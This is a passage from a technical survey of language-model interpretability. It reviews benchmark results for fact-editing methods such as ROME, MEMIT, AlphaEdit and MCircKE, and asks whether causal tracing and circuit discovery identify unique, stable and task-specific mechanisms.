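Protection for anything outside the sample depends on whether its key lies in directions that the sampled keys use. In the example, the edit would change the value for an unsampled key $(0.8, 0.6)$ by $0.6 \times 1.25 = 0.75$. A sample of Wikipedia facts may represent other Wikipedia subjects well, but there is less reason to expect it to cover the keys a model uses when it writes code or refuses a dangerous request.

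### From one edit to thousands

Most tests use CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Researchers repeat the test on paraphrases and check whether neighbouring facts, which concern similar subjects, keep their old answers. Like the logit difference, these scores compare only two answers, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would score about 50%.

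The table gives the original results of 2022 and 2024. In the sequential tests, the researchers made 2,000 edits in 20 batches of 100.

| Model and method | Edits | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Neighbours (before editing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 10,000 in one batch | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% (83.5%) |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 2,000 in sequence | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% (83.1%) |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 2,000 in sequence | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% (83.1%) |
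| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 2,000 in sequence | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% (89.5%) |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 2,000 in sequence | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% (89.5%) |

ROME, an earlier method that writes one fact at a time into one layer, did well up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. MEMIT made 10,000 edits at once with moderate damage to neighbouring facts. But on the same model, 2,000 edits made in successive batches did more damage, probably because each batch starts from weights that the previous ones disturbed. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) also found that sequential MEMIT edits steadily harmed neighbouring facts and made the model forget earlier edits, though it forgot only slightly more than a third as many as with ROME.

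AlphaEdit prevented much of this, but Llama 3's score on neighbouring facts still fell by more than 21 points, so the mathematical guarantee evidently doesn't extend to them. Llama 3 kept its original scores on six general language tasks through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, while the older methods had brought those scores close to zero after 2,000.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the success rates at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000.

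| Model | Edited facts at 2,000 | At 5,000 | At 10,000 | Neighbours at 2,000 | At 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% | 69.0% | 52.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% | 66.1% | 51.8% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% | 75.7% | 62.2% |

GPT-J appeared to lose its edited facts by around 5,000 edits and recover nearly all of them after another 5,000, while its scores on general tasks declined only gradually. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the free directions may fill up at around 5,000 edits, but that would make the recovery and the gradual decline surprising. They say the recovery may be an artefact of the evaluation. The collapse could equally be one, so this experiment doesn't locate the limit precisely.

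The damage to Llama 3 8B's general ability is clearer. By 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had fallen from over 0.8 to below 0.1. XSTest checks that a model refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Llama 3 8B's XSTest score was stable until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply.

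The text that edited models write may deteriorate after far fewer edits. At 2,000 edits, Suresh and Hariharan got incoherent output even though the success rates matched the published ones. A fault in the released code for generating text was part of the cause. Replacing that code brought the unedited models closer to the published scores, but the edited models' text was still incoherent. They couldn't determine whether the editing or another fault was responsible. Until someone does, a success rate of 99% is poor evidence that an edited model is usable.

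They also tried newer models. After 2,000 edits, Qwen2.5-3B scored 99.8% on the new facts and lost only 4 points on neighbouring ones. Gemma 2 2B scored just 45.3% on the new facts, possibly because it normalises each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which rescales the change that AlphaEdit calculated. Phi-3 scored 48.9%, but it had scored 46.4% before editing and only 54.5% on neighbouring facts. It seems not to have stored the original facts, so it is a poor test of whether a method can replace them.

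### Editing the route as well as the fact

An edited model can recall a new fact when asked directly but fail to use it in a question that takes several steps. Suppose we change Portugal's head of state in the model, then ask who is head of state of the country of which Fernando Santos is a citizen. The question doesn't mention Portugal, so the model first has to identify the country. By then, the computation may have passed the early layers where the edit stored the new fact. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits gave 61.5% accuracy on direct questions and 12.5% on questions of two to four steps.

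*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes MCircKE, which edits the circuit that answers the longer question. It pairs the question with a counterfactual one, such as one about Lionel Messi instead of Santos. It estimates the importance of every connection from averaged gradients, as Marks and colleagues did, and keeps the top few thousand. It then trains small additions to the weight matrices in this circuit, using only the direct statement of the new fact, and freezes the rest of the model.

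The table shows accuracy on multi-step questions, with accuracy on direct questions in brackets. CaKE is a rival method that trains the model on invented multi-step questions about the new fact.

| Model | ROME | CaKE | MCircKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 15.0% (53.0%) | 35.0% (71.7%) | 50.4% (64.9%) |
| GPT-2 XL | 12.5% (61.5%) | 40.5% (76.7%) | 49.0% (73.9%) |
| GPT-J | 23.2% (52.5%) | 56.3% (85.3%) | 59.3% (85.2%) |

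MCircKE's gain over CaKE is large in GPT-2 Large but only 3 points in GPT-J. MCircKE also somewhat lowers accuracy on direct questions in both GPT-2 models. Adding CaKE's training questions eliminated this drop but lowered multi-step accuracy to 47.3% in GPT-2 Large. Qwen2.5-7B answered 46.2% of multi-step questions correctly after editing with MCircKE, compared with 39.0% with ROME and 35.4% with CaKE.

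An experiment on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large supports the idea that the route matters. Training only the MLPs gave 58.9% on direct questions but 26.0% on multi-step ones. Training the circuit gave 73.2% and 67.7%, better than training the whole model (61.4% and 39.3%). However, MCircKE finds the circuit from a multi-step prompt that contains the fact, so an editor has to anticipate how people will use the fact. The experiments don't show whether the edit also works for multi-step questions that take a different route.

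The measured side effects were small. Scores changed by 0.10% on MMLU and by 0.24% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. ROME changed them by 0.06% and 0.41%, and ordinary LoRA training by 0.34% and 1.24%. But these are the effects of single edits, and most of the models are versions of GPT-2, which have little ability on such exams, so their scores had little room to fall.

Zhao and colleagues haven't tested thousands of sequential edits, and they warn that facts which share the same routing heads could interfere with each other. They found that circuits for different facts overlap much more than random circuits of the same size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports that even circuits for unrelated tasks share most of their heads and MLPs. An edit confined to one circuit can therefore still affect other tasks. *SCAN* (2026), which describes another circuit-based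 editor, reports near-perfect scores after 1,000 sequential edits, but AlphaEdit also did well at that scale.

### Whether location tells an editor where to edit

ROME and MEMIT edit layers chosen by causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method that Li and Janson repeated with an optimal constant. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing identifies the best layers to edit, using 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. They edited each fact with ROME at nine layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at that layer.

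The tracing effect and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, so an edit elsewhere can override what the original layer contributes. They still credit tracing with showing that the last token of the subject matters.

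Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, test whether a successful edit shows that the experimenter has found the right place in the model. They studied truthfulness in a model with 7 billion parameters, starting from the 16 of its 1,024 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple steering vector to these heads worked much better than adding one to random heads. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, the chosen heads did about as well as all the heads together, and random sets often did equally well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were as effective to edit as the whole model. The chosen heads' original advantage had come mostly from using a poor edit. This experiment concerns a general behaviour instead of a stored fact, but it weakens any claim about location that rests only on a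 successful edit.

Some later studies do find tracing useful. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process speech, edits were better and more specific at the layers and words with larger tracing effects. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared traced layers with the last three layers of Gemma 3. Editing the traced layers raised success from 94.8% to 95.2% and one measure of generalisation from 70.9% to 75.0%, but lowered a fine-grained measure of preservation from 19.8% to 17.4%. The last layers are also a weak baseline, since they were the only place where ROME failed in GPT-J.

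Other papers suggest that whether localisation helps editing depends on the unit being edited or the model. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons and reports better success and preservation than editors based on causal tracing, with some loss of fluency. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studies a network with a separate memory, where one site controls each fact and two-step questions read from the same site, so an editor has good reason to target it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that write by filling in blanks. Three localisation methods agreed with each other, but in a model called Dream their scores correlated only 0.33 with editing success, because edits worked well over a much wider range of layers. The paper therefore chose where to edit by trying the layers directly.

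MCircKE provides the strongest evidence here for localisation. Training its circuit gave 67.7% on multi-step questions, while training a random set of connections of the same size gave only 15.1%. Location may matter more for using a new fact in further reasoning than for changing the answer to a direct question. But the random set also did badly on direct questions, at 26.4%, so it may just have been harder to train. Zhao and colleagues didn't search for the best edit at the random connections, and that kind of search erased the difference between heads in Wang and Veitch's work.

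## When behaviour is preserved but the circuit is not unique

When a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour with everything outside it ablated, we can conclude that it is the mechanism the model uses only if no other circuit would have passed the same test. Papers rarely state this premise.

A circuit that preserves the behaviour may not be unique, for two reasons. The model may contain two separate routes, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. Or it may have one route with interchangeable parts. If that route needs component A together with either B or C, then {A, B} and {A, C} both preserve the behaviour. Ablation can distinguish these cases. Removing one of two separate routes leaves the other working, whereas removing either {A, B} or {A, C} destroys the behaviour because both contain A.

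### Counting every circuit in a small network

A language model has too many possible circuits to test exhaustively, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to test every one. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork with all other neurons and connections removed, and 85 made no errors.

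They then interpreted each circuit by listing, for each neuron, the logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit its activity given the gates already assigned to the neurons feeding it. The 85 circuits averaged about 536 complete interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

They also tried the opposite approach, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry its intermediate steps. A neuron counted as a match if swapping its activity between inputs changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. For just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

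These totals overstate the disagreement. In another XOR network, two of the listed interpretations differ only in the output neuron. Let $p$ and $q$ be the values of the two neurons that feed it. The output neuron computes "not $p$" under one interpretation and "$q$ and not $p$" under the other. These gates disagree only when $p$ and $q$ are both 0, which none of the four possible inputs causes. An experimenter could force both neurons to 0 and see which interpretation predicts the output. The swapping test doesn't do this, because it changes one variable of the algorithm at a time. Joint interventions could therefore eliminate some of the interpretations. The test for circuits was also lenient, since only the final answer had to match.

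Stricter conditions helped only partly. Preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra neuron justifies rejecting an entirely different explanation. Adding noise to the training inputs lowered the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but not reliably beyond four gates. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every internal state and justify whatever it leaves out, but they didn't test whether only one explanation would then remain.

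As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Attaching any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network. However, the layers they searched had three neurons or fewer, so this is weak evidence about transformers.

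### When prediction and control are enough

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts behaviour and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying quantities but give identical predictions, so an engineer can use either.

When several circuits preserve a model's behaviour, it doesn't matter which one a user picks if they all give the same predictions for the intended use. For example, someone who wants to know which prompts will confuse the model can test one circuit's predictions on new prompts. If the predictions hold up, the circuit is useful for that purpose, even though another circuit would have made the same ones.

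Finding one circuit that preserves the behaviour is not enough when rival circuits have matched the results so far but predict different results for the next intervention. A researcher who has found only one of two separate routes will wrongly expect removing it to end the behaviour, which could be serious if the behaviour is a dangerous ability. Finding one circuit that passes the test also doesn't show that the model has no other way to produce the behaviour, because that claim requires ruling out every other circuit.

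The explanation of a model's circuits can also change while its behaviour is preserved. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026) found in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* that small changes to image models can alter the pictures researchers use to interpret their circuits while barely affecting the models' accuracy.

### Different circuits for common and rare words

In language models, researchers can instead repeat an automatic search and see whether it finds the same circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues did this for a simple copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model had to output the target. In four conditions, all the words came from a single frequency band, ranging from rare to common, and a fifth condition mixed the bands. The search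 tested connections one at a time and removed those whose ablation barely changed the output. The researchers ran the search three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

Overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In Pythia-1.4B, this averaged 0.366 for circuits from different word-frequency bands. If each circuit had 100 connections, they would share about 54. The overlap was only slightly higher, at 0.385, when both circuits came from the same band, so most of the variation had nothing to do with word frequency. The low overlap between bands therefore does not show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

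The circuits also worked outside the band used to find them. In Pythia-1.4B, they averaged 88% accuracy on that band and 86% on the others. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions performed almost as well as a full circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested connections that they describe as specific to one band. Adding these to the connections shared by all five conditions raised accuracy in Pythia-1.4B by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 on the others. In every model, though, the reported gain equals the whole accuracy gap between the shared connections and the full circuit. The added set may therefore include connections found in two, three or four conditions, which we would expect to work across bands.

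The scores also depend on the direction of transfer, which the averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones, while circuits found with more common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger and containing most of what the others use. Whether or not that explanation is right, the circuits for more common words in this model cannot fully replace those for rarer words.

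Removing any one of the 75 circuits from the model lowered accuracy to below 0.5%, even though a circuit in Pythia-1.4B contains only about 3% of the connections. This suggests one route with interchangeable parts, because a separate route outside the circuit should have kept working. The heads that carry out the standard induction mechanism were also concentrated in the shared connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues are more cautious, and say that only targeted ablations of several circuits could show whether the model also has independent pathways.

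Another of their experiments adds little. They copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, and the output followed the copied stream as reliably as it did when both prompts came from the same band. But in three of the five models, this worked best at the last layer. By then the model has done almost all of its computation, so the output was bound to follow the copied stream, however the model had arrived at the answer.

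A control experiment strengthens the main result. The researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. The overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms when the difference is this large, but it might miss a subtler one.

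Other differences between circuits do accompany differences in behaviour. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 kinds by the number of digits in each operand and measured how much every connection in Gemma-2-2B mattered for each kind. The ranking of connections differed between sums with a longer first number and sums with a longer second number. Accuracy also differed, in some cases by more than 20 points between one kind of sum and the kind with the two lengths swapped. A model that used the fact that order doesn't matter in addition should treat the two alike. But Sun didn't test whether the circuit for one kind of sum works on another, so the results don't show whether the model uses two mechanisms or one that works less well on some sums.

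### How much depends on the sample and the settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced the variation to the scores that searches use to choose connections. They measured the exact effect of ablating each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. When the effect was estimated with a common gradient-based method, the variation often exceeded the average. A connection near the cutoff can therefore enter or leave the circuit when a few prompts change.

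They then drew 100 new samples from each dataset, allowing prompts to repeat, and ran the search again on each sample. Across three tasks and three models, the average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.561, or about 72 shared connections if each circuit had 100. But on average these circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts. Many of them hadn't preserved the behaviour, so the differences between them are poor evidence that several good circuits exist.

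On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, six of seven search settings gave circuits that disagreed with the model on 19 to 20% of prompts. Yet a circuit with 10 connections shared only three of them with another that had 28. A researcher who ran only one of these searches would have had no reason to suspect from its score that the other circuit existed.

This instability doesn't prove that the circuit is not unique, because more prompts or better estimates might make the searches converge. True non-uniqueness would remain even with unlimited data. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They acknowledge that their measure counts every connection equally, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by connections that vary from search to search. Bayat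 Makou and colleagues found such a core in the copying task, and they recommend running at least three searches and keeping the connections that appear in most of them.

### Stable circuits and specific circuits

A circuit can be stable because it contains parts that the model needs for almost every task. Li and Subramani therefore tested both consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across prompts for a task, and specific if ablating it harms that task more than ablating another task's circuit does. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and school science questions. For each prompt, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest estimated effect. A task's circuit contained every part selected on at least half of that task's prompts.

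| Measure | Attention heads and whole MLPs | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent but hardly specific, and circuits made of neurons were the opposite. Ablating the few neurons that recurred still usually did much more harm than ablating random neurons. Indirect object identification was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like those made of neurons, so switching to features didn't produce circuits that were both consistent and specific.

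A second way of estimating effects gave the same contrast but produced circuits with very different parts. For heads and MLPs, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average. The first method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

These results complicate any attempt to edit several circuits at once. Two circuits with 100 components each and an overlap of 0.56 share about 72. Two edits, each confined to its own circuit, would therefore change many of the same components and could strengthen or cancel each other.

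Editing only the components that tasks don't share doesn't reliably protect the other tasks. When Li and Subramani ablated the components found in one task's circuit but not in another's, accuracy on the other tasks usually fell at least as much as on the intended one. The exception was addition, where the model lost 95% of its accuracy, compared with an average of 25% on the other tasks. Edits to neurons would interfere less across tasks, because neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlap. But an edit to the few neurons that recur across prompts may miss others that the model uses only on particular prompts.

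Keeping only the components that repeated searches agree on could make the problem worse, because the most stable components may be the ones every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were whole MLPs. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't test whether their stable core for copying also supports other tasks. Anyone editing a model should therefore compare the stable core with circuits for unrelated tasks before changing it, and test the edits together as well as separately. However, Li and Subramani zeroed entire components, and changing a component's output along one direction may do less damage elsewhere.
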